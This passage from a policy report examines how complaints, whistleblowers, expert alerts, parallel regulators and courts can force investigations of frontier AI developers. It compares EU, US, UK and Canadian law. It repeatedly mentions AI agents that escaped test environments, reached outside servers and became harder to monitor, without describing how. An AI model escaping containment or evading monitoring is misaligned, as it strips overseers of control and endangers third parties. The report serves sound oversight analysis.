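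The EDPB's members also had a stronger interest in further investigation than most supervisors had in condemning their colleagues in the Danske case. Meta's users live all over Europe, and The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025) traces the dispute partly to complainants in Belgium. An authority that deferred to Ireland would have had to explain to its own residents why nobody was examining their complaint.

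A higher AI regulator should therefore ask whether the first-line regulator left a serious suspicion unexamined. It shouldn't have to find that the first-line regulator acted unlawfully. The first-line regulator's officials should explain their decision but not vote, and some voters should come from outside the regulators altogether.

The EDPB made no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The EDPB takes this as a sign that national authorities are resolving more disputes by agreement. National authorities may also be widening their investigations earlier because they know the others can outvote them, which would be the most useful effect of a higher body. But they could equally be avoiding difficult disputes, and the absence of decisions does not show which explanation is right.

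### Where AI has no higher regulator

Neither procedure would help with a frontier developer in Europe today, because the Commission's AI Office is the only regulator of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The EU could adapt the EDPB's procedure by letting national authorities object when the AI Office closes a serious case without evaluating the model. A majority could then require an evaluation.

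The national authorities would know less about frontier models than the AI Office does, but they would only need to recognise that an important question was still open, not run the evaluation themselves. For example, an official can notice that nobody has obtained the network records without understanding how an agent escaped from a test environment.

A country with one AI regulator would have to create a higher body. Filling it with technical specialists would take them away from the regulator and the auditors, which already have too few. A small panel with legal powers and a budget for outside advice would probably be enough, because it would only have to decide whether an examination should happen.

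### What a parallel regulator can examine

An official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The FTC's main statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A safety claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers about something that affects their choices. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests agents only in sealed environments, but the employee's logs show that the agents reached machines outside them. The FTC could demand internal records to find out whether the claim was true. But if the developer had made no such claim, or had warned customers that its agents sometimes escaped, it would not have deceived them, even though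 the agents would be just as dangerous.

The ban on unfair practices comes closer to covering the danger itself. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. It has used this test against companies with poor data security. Applying it to a model that only the developer's staff use would be harder, because the people at risk may not be the company's customers. The FTC might also need an audit to show that injury was likely.

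Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand written reports from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. These reports could establish how several developers isolate their tests, but they would not give an auditor access to any of the companies. The FTC has usually obtained audits at the end of a case. In 2011, for example, Google and Facebook settled FTC charges by agreeing to independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. Audits under such a settlement could improve a developer's future conduct, but would probably come too late to explain a recent incident.

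State attorneys general enforce similar consumer-protection laws and don't need the FTC's permission. They can act quickly, as when 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its records two weeks after it disclosed its role in the breach. They can also uncover unpublished facts, as California's allegation about OpenAI's unreported incidents suggests. But an attorney general still has to connect those facts to a violation of state law, and a company facing a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer more.

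Data protection authorities can act in parallel. In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used people's public posts to develop its Grok models. It was still gathering information at the end of the year. The inquiry covers personal data and what X told its users, so it would not show whether Grok could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

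Another regulator may have powers that the specialist regulator lacks. Ireland's Data Protection Commission inspected TikTok's offices in November 2025, after the company admitted giving it inaccurate information about storing European users' data in China. If a developer's AI agents broke into a database of personal information, data protection officials might be able to enter the developer's European offices when the EU's AI Office could not. But they could ask only about personal data, and the relevant engineers and servers might be in California.

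### When parallel regulators wait or duplicate work

When several regulators have the power to act, each may assume that another is better placed to do so. The FTC might leave a technical fault to the Commerce Department while Commerce waits for the FTC's findings, and an attorney general with a small budget might wait for both. The public would then hear that three agencies were following events, even though none had examined the model.

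A company can also use one set of proceedings to delay another. When Meta appealed a DPC decision, it persuaded Ireland's High Court to adjourn the appeal until an EU court decided a separate WhatsApp case. The Court of Appeal reversed the adjournment in May 2025, holding that related proceedings elsewhere did not justify a blanket stay. Regulators should be equally reluctant to suspend their own work because another agency has opened a case.

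If several regulators act, they may ask for the same logs in different formats and interview the same engineers repeatedly. This takes up the developer's time and can distract its staff from fixing the fault. The regulators could agree that one will collect the evidence they all need while the others ask only about matters specific to their own laws. The EDPB already runs a taskforce through which national authorities exchange information about investigations of generative AI companies with no European establishment.

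The lead agency should coordinate with the other agencies but not be able to veto their audits. If the lead agency has not started examining the suspected fault within, say, 30 days, the others should be free to go ahead. Some duplication is worth accepting, because a second agency may ask for a record the first overlooked.

### Pre-emption as the loss of a parallel route

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state law, can prevent states from stepping in. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state AI rules, so if the responsible federal officials ignored an alarming report, a state could not use its own AI audit law to order an audit.

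Attorneys general might keep their general consumer-protection powers, depending on the final wording and how courts read it. Even then, they would lose the evidence that state laws produce by making developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Without it, they could still sue over a misleading claim but would be less likely to find out that it was misleading.

Supporters of pre-emption have a good argument for uniform rules. If 50 states required different audits, developers would spend heavily on compliance, and the few qualified auditors would repeat each other's work. Uniform rules can still have more than one enforcer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, lets state attorneys general enforce federal consumer-finance law, usually after notifying the federal regulator, which can join the case.

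Congress could do the same for AI by setting one national standard for audits and letting states enforce it. A state with specific evidence against a developer would notify the federal regulator and wait 30 days. If the regulator had not opened an adequate investigation by then, the state could ask a federal court to order an audit under the national standard, so the developer would still face only one set of rules.

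## Complaints, expert warnings and auditors' reports that require a response

Anyone who suspects a fault in an AI model can send the evidence to a regulator. The law may require the regulator to investigate, to reply with reasons, or merely to receive the evidence. For frontier models, most existing channels require only receipt. Competition law and workplace safety law impose stronger duties and filter complaints so that they don't overwhelm the regulator.

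### A complaint that nobody had to answer

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as the company's first model with "High" cyber capability. Within about a week the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The group complained to the state's attorney general, alleging that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) at this level of capability, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

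OpenAI said it had complied. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. Its own tests suggested that this model could not.

An official could have resolved much of this dispute by deciding what the framework meant and having someone independent test how long the model could work alone. But SB 53 doesn't oblige the attorney general to investigate a complaint, or even to tell the complainant that the office has decided not to. No outcome is publicly known. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but the reported allegations concern agents that escaped the company's control, so they don't settle what the framework required in February. Other developers with similar wording in their frameworks still don't know how the state interprets it.

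SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously, and to update them every month on the company's investigation. This gives those employees a stronger right to a response from their employer than the public has from the state, so an engineer may hear more from the company under suspicion than an outside group hears from the attorney general.

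### The EU's complaint and whistleblower channels

The AI Office has three channels for reports, and the right one depends on the sender's relationship to the developer. Any person or organisation can use the public complaints tool, but it covers AI systems, such as chatbots, not the models they run on. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers. A user could complain that a chatbot manipulates people, but not that its developer failed to secure the model.

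Even an eligible complainant can't insist on a reasoned reply. The complainant receives a reference number, and the Office says whether the complaint falls outside its remit. Authorities must take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*, but an authority could do that and still decide to do nothing.

Because of the exclusion, most safety organisations have no formal way to complain about models. In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, instead wrote an open letter to the European Council, which is free to ignore it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims.

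Businesses that build AI systems on a general-purpose model can file a complaint under Article 89(2). They must explain why they qualify and give reasons for alleging a breach of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission promises to examine the complaints, but it gives no deadline and doesn't promise to explain its decision.

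These businesses see how a model behaves in their own products but seldom see how its developer tests it. They must also identify themselves, which is uncomfortable for a company whose product depends on the developer, even though the Commission treats complaints confidentially. Victims have no right to complain unless they also build AI systems on a general-purpose model. Hugging Face held some of the best evidence about the July breach, but it could have used this channel only if it met that condition.

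The employee with computer logs could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which covers general-purpose models. It is open to people with a professional connection to a developer, and *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can stay anonymous and still answer officials' questions through a secure inbox. Those follow-up questions are valuable because a log that looks alarming may need a short explanation from the person who copied it.

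The Office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Of the three channels, this one comes closest to imposing a duty to reply. But the Office may say only that it has looked at the report and closed it, and the employee can't then require anyone to examine the developer.

### The scientific panel's qualified alert

The AI Act's most formal outside warning is the qualified alert, which a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can issue. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

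The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out most of the procedure:

1. Panel members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this on their own initiative, without asking the AI Office.
2. They write down the relevant facts, their reasons and a point of contact at the developer. They may include information they have gathered themselves.
3. A majority of the panel's members votes to send it.
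4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require the developer to correct a problem.
5. If it chooses to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. If not, it closes the alert.

The alert therefore requires a decision but not an investigation. The two-week period begins only when the alert is complete, and the Office can pause this period by asking for more information.

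The regulation also does not expressly require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This is strange, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help or the panel's request for information from a developer. A warning that most of the EU's chosen experts support deserves at least as much explanation, and one sentence added to the regulation could require it.

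Winning the vote could be difficult because it takes a majority of all members, including those who don't vote. A full panel of 60 needs 31 votes, so if 20 members are busy or unsure, 31 of the remaining 40 must agree. The panel could make this easier through its own rules, which may include a "silence procedure" that treats members who don't respond as consenting.

The panel also depends on the AI Office, the body it is supposed to warn. The Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide its secretariat. Members receive fees only for tasks that the Office has requested, so they are apparently unpaid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. The panel can request a developer's documents only if a third of its members support the request and a rapporteur, the member who leads a task, makes it. Officials appoint the rapporteurs, and the Office can refuse the request. Without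 documents, the panel may struggle to describe a "concrete" risk.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to start relying on the scientific panel's alerts in August 2025, a year before it gained full investigative powers. But it appointed the panel's experts only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that year.

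There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert since. Neither the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, nor its main page on the group, *AI Act Scientific Panel*, mentions one. At the November meeting, members were still working out the scope of their first projects. The Commission must normally publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but that rule doesn't mention alerts, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

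The experts have influenced enforcement without issuing an alert. After their special meeting on 9 October, they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This cooperation is encouraging, but the Office was already looking into both companies. The experts haven't yet tried issuing an alert when the Office preferred not to act, which is when an alert would matter most.

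### Super-complaints in Britain

British competition law guarantees some complainants a published answer. Under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002, consumer bodies chosen by ministers, including Which? and Citizens Advice, can make a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) alleging that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days, stating whether it will act, what it will do and why.

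The CMA can still decline to act. In 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale complained about pubs that had to buy their beer from the company that owned them, and the Office of Fair Trading replied within the deadline that it would take no action. It did act on a 2005 complaint by Citizens Advice about payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. It studied the market and referred it for a full investigation in February 2007, about 17 months after the complaint.

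When a regulator gives reasons for refusing to act on a complaint, the complainant can respond to them. If the regulator says that a developer's network records disproved an allegation, for example, the complainant can drop it or point out that the records cover the wrong week. A minister deciding whether to override the refusal, or a court reviewing it, also has a decision to examine.

A complaints procedure for AI would need a deadline shorter than 90 days, because developers release major models so often. A regulator that only has to decide whether to look further could reply within 30. The procedure should also allow complaints about a suspected fault at one company, including in a model that no consumer has used.

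Choosing which bodies to designate would be harder than in consumer law. A consumer group may know little about AI agents, and a specialist evaluator may depend on developers for access or money. Ministers might also leave out the organisations they most dislike. A parliamentary committee could choose the bodies instead, using published criteria for expertise and funding.

### Applications that compel an inquiry

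Under sections 9 and 10 of Canada's Competition Act, the Commissioner of Competition must begin an inquiry, not just reply, when any six adults who live in Canada apply for one. The applicants must believe that someone has committed an offence under the Act or that there are grounds for certain orders against a company. They must give their names and addresses and summarise their evidence in a formal declaration.

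In 2022 Canada's Competition Bureau opened an inquiry into the Royal Bank of Canada's climate claims after six residents applied with the support of environmental groups. The residents did not need to be customers of the bank or to have lost money.

The duty is limited, because the commissioner decides what the inquiry needs to cover and can discontinue it at any time. A commissioner who discontinues an inquiry must tell the applicants why and report to the minister. The applicants can ask the minister to review the decision, and the minister can order further inquiry. Outsiders can therefore take a refusal to someone who can reverse it, which the draft ministerial power set out earlier does not allow.

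In the United States, section 8(f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets workers or their representatives request an inspection if they believe that a breach of a safety standard threatens physical harm or that an imminent danger exists. They sign a written request describing the grounds, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) withholds their names from the employer if they ask. If OSHA finds reasonable grounds, it must inspect as soon as practicable. If it finds none, it must tell the workers in writing, and they can ask a more senior official to review the decision.

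This is probably the best model for the employee's logs. It gives a right to the people most likely to have first-hand evidence, and the agency has to inspect only if that evidence is credible. But the employee couldn't use the existing law, because OSHA has no standard on AI agents escaping from test environments and the logs may not show any physical danger.

OSHA often responds to less serious or informal complaints by asking the employer for a written account instead of sending an inspector. A complaint process for AI modeled on OSHA's should not do this. A written account may be enough for a blocked fire exit, since the employer can send a photograph of the cleared door, but a developer's letter saying that its agents never left the test environment is much harder to check without the developer's network records.

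### The FRONTIER Act's referral duty

Under the FRONTIER Act, only verification organisations would have to refer a suspected catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, so the duty would cover only risks at the very largest developers.

| Developer under the bill | Who would examine it | Who would have to refer a suspected catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very large: $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | An annual auditor and a verification organisation | The verification organisation, within 72 hours |
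| Large: $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending | An annual auditor | Nobody |
| Any other that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model | Nobody | Nobody |

The Secretary's power to restrict a model would cover all three groups, so the warning system would be much narrower than the power it is meant to support. Revenue and spending are also poor measures of danger. A younger company might train a model as capable as the leaders' while earning and spending less, and its security might be worse. If its annual auditor found evidence of a catastrophic risk, the auditor would not have to do anything beyond finishing the report.

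Extending the referral duty to annual auditors would cover the middle group with little extra work, because those auditors would already have the evidence. American securities law has a similar rule for listed companies of every size. If the auditor of a company's accounts reports a material illegal act that management hasn't dealt with, the board must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission.

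Developers in the smallest group would have no outside examiner, so a warning would have to come from their staff or the public. The bill would let anyone submit a confidential incident report to the Under Secretary of Commerce. But it omits the whistleblower protection that was in the discussion draft, so an employee who properly reported a loss of control could lose her job for it.

Even a referral wouldn't oblige the Secretary to act, and the employee's logs might show a serious fault well below the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk. A better rule would let examiners refer smaller faults to the Under Secretary and require a written decision on each referral.

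### Floods of complaints and tactical use by rivals

A right to a response can overwhelm a small regulator. If a reasoned reply takes a specialist three days, five hundred complaints would take 1,500 working days. That is nearly a year's work for seven people, more than half of a technical staff of twelve. Language models make the problem worse because they let anyone write a detailed, plausible complaint in minutes. Every existing right described here therefore has some filter.

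| Route | Filter | What the authority must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU downstream complaint | The complainant builds AI systems on a general-purpose model | Examine the information | None stated |
| EU whistleblower tool | A professional connection to a developer | Give feedback | Three months, or six exceptionally |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Decide whether to act | Two weeks from a complete alert |
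| UK super-complaint | A body that ministers have designated | Publish a response with reasons | 90 days |
| Canadian application | Six adult residents and a formal declaration | Begin an inquiry | None fixed |
| US inspection request | Workers or their representatives, with reasonable grounds | Inspect, or refuse in writing | As soon as practicable |

Accepting complaints only from designated organisations reduces the number of complaints most. If ten organisations each made two complaints a year, and each complaint took ten working days to answer, the total would be 200 working days a year, which one person could handle. But this restriction excludes anyone whom no designated organisation wants to help, and an engineer with secret logs may not want to show them to a campaign group.

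Requiring a minimum of evidence is fairer than screening complaints by who made them. The specific-evidence requirement for an audit would be too strict at this stage, but a complainant could be required to identify the developer and state one fact that officials could check, such as when an agent contacted an outside server. This would screen out complaints that express only general alarm about AI. It would not screen out a fabricated log, so officials would still need to test the material.

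A vote of experts is the hardest filter to game when deciding which warnings require a response. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, worried that the EU's national quotas would fill seats with generalists far from the work of leading developers. The panel the Commission appointed looks stronger than he feared. It includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Still, 60 experts from more than 30 countries won't move quickly, and some may hesitate to accuse a company on thin evidence. A third of the panel can already back a request for a developer's documents. The rules could also let a third oblige the AI Office to give a reasoned reply, and let a majority compel an evaluation.

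An AI law could combine these filters by placing stronger duties on the regulator when a warning has been better tested. Anyone could send evidence, and the regulator would acknowledge it and consider whether the developer should preserve its records. Designated organisations, and employees with first-hand evidence, would receive a decision with reasons within 30 days. A majority vote of an expert panel, or a referral from an auditor, would require the regulator to open an inquiry. The regulator could close the inquiry early, as Canada's commissioner can, but would have to explain why.

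Complaints from rivals are a different problem, because they may be well written and supported by real evidence. A developer could pay a friendly organisation to complain about a competitor a week before a launch or share sale, hoping that the news alone would hurt the competitor. The EU's downstream channel may allow this. The Commission's guidance doesn't say that a business may complain only about the model it uses, so a customer of one developer could perhaps complain about another.

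Complainants should have to disclose who paid for their work, and the regulator should normally keep a complaint confidential until it has decided what to do. Canada conducts its competition inquiries in private. Frontier developers and anyone acting for them should have no right to a reasoned reply when they complain about a competitor. They could still send evidence, and the regulator should use whatever it can verify, because a rival's engineers may be the first outsiders to notice that a model is behaving strangely.

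## Courts and the decision not to investigate

Someone whose complaint a regulator has rejected or ignored can sometimes take the regulator to court. The judges decide only whether the refusal was lawful, so a poor decision that the regulator reached properly will usually stand. The regulator may lose if it misread the statute, ignored important evidence or gave inadequate reasons. Even then, the complainant normally gets a fresh decision instead of an audit, and the regulator may refuse again as long as it doesn't repeat the mistake.

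### What a complainant can win

In August 2005 Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT) decided not to refer the grocery market for a full investigation. The Association of Convenience Stores challenged the decision under section 179 of the Enterprise Act, which lets anyone "aggrieved" by a decision about a market reference apply to the Competition Appeal Tribunal. It was the first such case the tribunal had heard (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2005). Within four weeks the OFT conceded that its reasoning was insufficient, and on 1 November the tribunal quashed the decision.

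The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Ruling (Setting Aside of Decision)* (2005) explains that, under the Act, the tribunal could only dismiss the application or quash the decision and send it back to the OFT, so it could not refer the market itself. The OFT had already spent nine months on the question and proposed to spend another eight. The tribunal thought this much too long for deciding whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. It believed it could set a timetable in a suitable case, but it had too little information to set one here, so it urged the OFT to hurry instead. It also thought someone could arguably challenge a failure to decide within a reasonable time.

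The OFT proposed a reference on 9 March 2006 and confirmed in May, in *The grocery market* (2006), that it still favoured one. The association got its investigation only because the OFT changed its mind. A regulator that told the employee with the computer logs only that it does not comment on operational matters would be about as vulnerable to a legal challenge as the OFT was. If it lost, it could obtain the developer's network records or refuse again with fuller reasons.

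Courts also limit who may sue. British judges require claimants to have a sufficient interest in the matter, and they often accept that campaign groups have one. American federal courts require a concrete injury that a ruling would probably remedy, and an employee worried about some logs may not have one. Hugging Face was injured, but it would have to show that an audit now would protect it from further harm. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make federal officials arrest more immigrants, because a plaintiff normally has no legal interest in whether the government enforces the law against someone else.

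### The American presumption against review

An American complainant who meets that requirement must also overcome a presumption that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Court ruled against the prisoners.

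In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. The Court reasoned that an agency has to consider whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win, and whether its staff's time would be better spent elsewhere, and that judges know much less about these questions. It added that a refusal to act does not usually coerce anyone, and that it resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which American courts have long left to the executive.

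Congress can rebut the presumption by giving an agency guidelines to follow. The justices contrasted the FDA's law, which "authorized" investigations, with a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. In an earlier case, a union member had been able to challenge the Secretary's refusal to sue.

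The prisoners also relied on a policy statement in which the FDA said it was "obligated" to investigate some uses of approved drugs. The justices found the statement vague and noted that the FDA had attached it to a proposed rule that the agency never adopted. An AI regulator's published promise to investigate serious incidents might be just as hard to enforce.

The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether judges could review a refusal based solely on an agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction, or a policy of inaction so extreme that the agency has abandoned its duties. The jurisdiction exception could help if a regulator wrongly decided that its statute did not cover models in testing. Abandonment is much harder to prove. A Department of Justice brief describes a case in which opponents of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission refusal argued that the commission had abandoned its duties. The appeals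 court rejected that argument and found no standards in the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's own regulations that would let it review the decision.

Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the majority's presumption against judicial review. He would have reviewed the FDA's reasons and deferred to its priorities unless there was evidence that it had abused its discretion. His approach would suit AI better, because it would protect an overworked regulator but not one that never read the file. But the majority's rule is the law. According to its critics, the FRONTIER Act would not tell the Under Secretary of Commerce when to investigate an incident, so a complainant would have little basis for rebutting the presumption.

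### Which duties a court will enforce

An American court can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires, such as issuing a particular decision. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management had let off-road vehicles damage land in Utah. The bureau had a legal duty to keep the land suitable for preservation as wilderness. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the law imposed only a general duty and left the bureau to choose how to protect the land.

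The groups also pointed to the bureau's own land use plans, but the justices treated these as statements of priorities that depended on money and other work. A delay also could not be unreasonable if the law did not require the action. If a statute sets a deadline but leaves the outcome to the agency, a court can order the agency to decide without telling it what to decide.

On this reasoning, an employee could not enforce a statute that told a regulator to "ensure that frontier models are safe". If the statute instead required the regulator to decide within 30 days whether the logs justify an audit, a judge could order it to make that decision, but the regulator could still decide against an audit.

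Courts are more willing to review a refusal to make rules than a decision not to investigate. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, because Congress had given the state a right to contest the rejection of its petition and the refusal exposed the state to a real risk of harm. The agency had argued, among other things, that regulating at that time would be unwise. The Court held that the statute required the agency to base its answer on whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, and sent the case back.

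A similar petition could help with AI if the problem was a gap in the rules. If the Commerce Department refused to require fuller incident reports, for example, a complainant might get a court to examine the department's reasons. But a new rule would apply to future reports, so no one would learn from it what happened in the employee's case.

### The right to sue the Federal Election Commission

American campaign-finance law, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces, goes further than any of these cases because it can let a complainant take the regulator's place. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30109. Enforcement*, anyone who believes that someone has broken the law can file a signed, sworn and notarised complaint.

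The procedure has four steps:

1. The complainant can sue if the FEC dismisses the complaint or does nothing for 120 days. PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, notes that a suit over a dismissal must follow within 60 days.
2. A federal judge in Washington decides whether the dismissal or delay was contrary to law.
3. If it was, the judge can order the FEC to conform to the ruling within 30 days.
4. If the FEC does not conform, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

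The last step makes this model unusual. A complainant who has won in court against the regulator doesn't have to rely on it to act, and can sue the party they complained about, using the court's ordinary powers to obtain documents. In an AI case, the employee or a designated organisation could sue the developer and ask the judge to order an independent audit.

Complainants still have to show an injury. End Citizens United (ECU), a campaign group, sued the Federal Election Commission in August 2021 after the commission dismissed its complaints. ECU (2021) argued that the law entitled it to information about campaign money, which it used to educate the public and decide which candidates to support. An AI statute could similarly help complainants show an injury by giving the public a right to a summary of audit findings, although a court might still ask what use each complainant had for the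 summary.

Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington have greatly weakened the model. Both arose from complaints by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group. The FEC needs four votes to proceed, so a tie among its members can end a case, and courts treat the reasons of those who voted against proceeding as the commission's own. In the first case, decided in 2018, those members had invoked prosecutorial discretion, partly because the group under suspicion no longer existed. The court held that it could not review a dismissal based on prosecutorial discretion.

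In the 2021 case, the commissioners who blocked the investigation had written a long legal analysis and mentioned discretion only briefly. The appeals court held that this mention was enough to prevent review, even if the legal analysis was wrong. Judge Millett dissented, arguing that commissioners could now avoid review of any dismissal by adding a sentence about discretion. Her objection is hard to answer, since Congress had expressly told the courts to decide whether dismissals were contrary to law.

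In 2012, the watchdog group CREW complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about another group, American Action Network. CREW twice persuaded a judge that the FEC's dismissals of the complaint were unlawful, and in 2018 it sued American Action Network directly. The judge threw out that suit in 2022 because of the 2021 ruling that courts cannot review a dismissal when the FEC relies on its discretion. An AI law that copied this model would have to state that courts can review a regulator's refusal to investigate even in that situation.

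### Priorities and reasons in EU law

EU courts also let regulators choose their priorities but expect them to explain the choice. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), an Italian car dealer complained that BMW's Italian subsidiary had stopped supplying it, and the European Commission declined to investigate. The court now called the General Court held that the Commission need not investigate every competition complaint. The Commission could consider how important the suspected breach was for the common market, how likely it was to prove the breach, and how much work that would take. It could also consider that Italian courts could deal with the dispute.

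In return, the Commission had to examine the complainant's facts and legal arguments carefully and give reasons for rejecting them. The judges could then check for errors of law or fact and for obvious errors of judgment. The dealer lost, but this is a sensible standard for an AI regulator. The AI Office could still move its two best specialists to a more serious case, but a court could overturn a refusal that ignored the network addresses in the employee's logs.

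The *Automec* standard applied to someone with a formal right to complain. For frontier models, a business with such a right under Article 89(2) of the AI Act has the best argument for similar treatment. The Commission could not send that business to a national court or regulator instead, so a refusal to investigate should be harder to justify, though no court has yet ruled on this.

If the Commission says nothing, a complainant can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the EU's founding treaty. The complainant must first formally ask the Commission to act. If the Commission has not stated its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to sue. A refusal counts as a position, so the Commission can end this type of action by sending a letter of refusal, which the complainant would then have to challenge.

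An individual can use Article 265 only to obtain an act that the Commission should have addressed to them, or one that would affect them much as it would an addressee. An employee who wants officials to examine a developer is asking for an act addressed to someone else. Member states and the European Parliament don't face this restriction, but they would need to identify a duty that the Commission had breached, and the AI Act says only that the AI Office "may" evaluate a model.

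EU data protection law gives complainants stronger rights. A person can sue a national authority that has not told them about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months. In case C-26/22, two people complained that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, kept records of their discharge from debt long after the public register had deleted them. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected their complaints and argued that a court could check only whether it had handled them properly. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that national courts must fully review the substance of such a decision.

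In September 2024, the Court of Justice held in C-768/21 that a data protection authority need not impose a penalty for every breach, for instance if the company has already ended the problem and made sure that it won't recur. In that case, a bank employee had looked at a customer's data without authorisation, and the bank had disciplined her. The customer wanted the Hesse authority to fine the bank.

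Together, these rulings let a complainant dispute whether a breach occurred but not demand a particular punishment. A similar division would work for AI, but the complainant should also be able to argue that the regulator investigated too little to support its conclusion, because without an audit a court may have no reliable facts to review. The Data Protection Board already corrects inadequate investigations of this kind.

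### Whether a regulator may change its mind

A regulator that has closed a case may later want to reopen it. The Court of Appeal's *CMA v Apple Inc. & Ors* (2023) concerned mobile browsers and cloud gaming. In December 2021, six months into a market study, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had reasonable grounds to suspect a problem, but it declined to refer the market for investigation because it expected Parliament to give it better powers soon. The legislation was delayed, and the CMA consulted again and made the reference in November 2022.

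Apple argued that the CMA had only one chance to decide whether to investigate after a market study, and that the time limits had passed. The Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed in March 2023, holding that companies in a market were "entitled to be left alone" once the CMA had considered that market. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling eight months later. It held that the time limits for the market study did not restrict the CMA's separate power to refer a market for investigation whenever it has reasonable suspicion. The court said the Act's main purpose was to protect competition and consumers, and that nothing in the Act entitled a company to only one investigation.

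Lord Justice Arnold found the case harder than his colleagues did. The CMA's lawyer had accepted that, read literally, the provisions on market studies covered what the CMA had done, and that using the separate power merely to avoid the time limits would be unlawful. An AI statute should prevent this argument by stating that a refusal never stops the regulator from acting later. Developers would lose some certainty, but a regulator that feared being bound by its first decision might delay making it.

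The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the CMA had been entitled to wait for new legislation, though it thought the point arguable. British AI regulators could easily make the same excuse while Parliament considers new powers over frontier developers. If the evidence is strong enough to justify an audit under existing powers, a bill that might pass next year is a poor reason to wait, especially when records may disappear.

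### When a developer challenges the order

Developers can also challenge an audit order in court, and those most likely to receive one can afford excellent lawyers. Challenges to competition investigations show where such an order could fail.

In February 2017 European Commission officials raided the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché. Much of the evidence behind the raids came from interviews with suppliers. In March 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions because the officials had not properly recorded those interviews. A regulator that relies on a telephone call with a whistleblower should therefore make a proper record of it before drafting an audit order.

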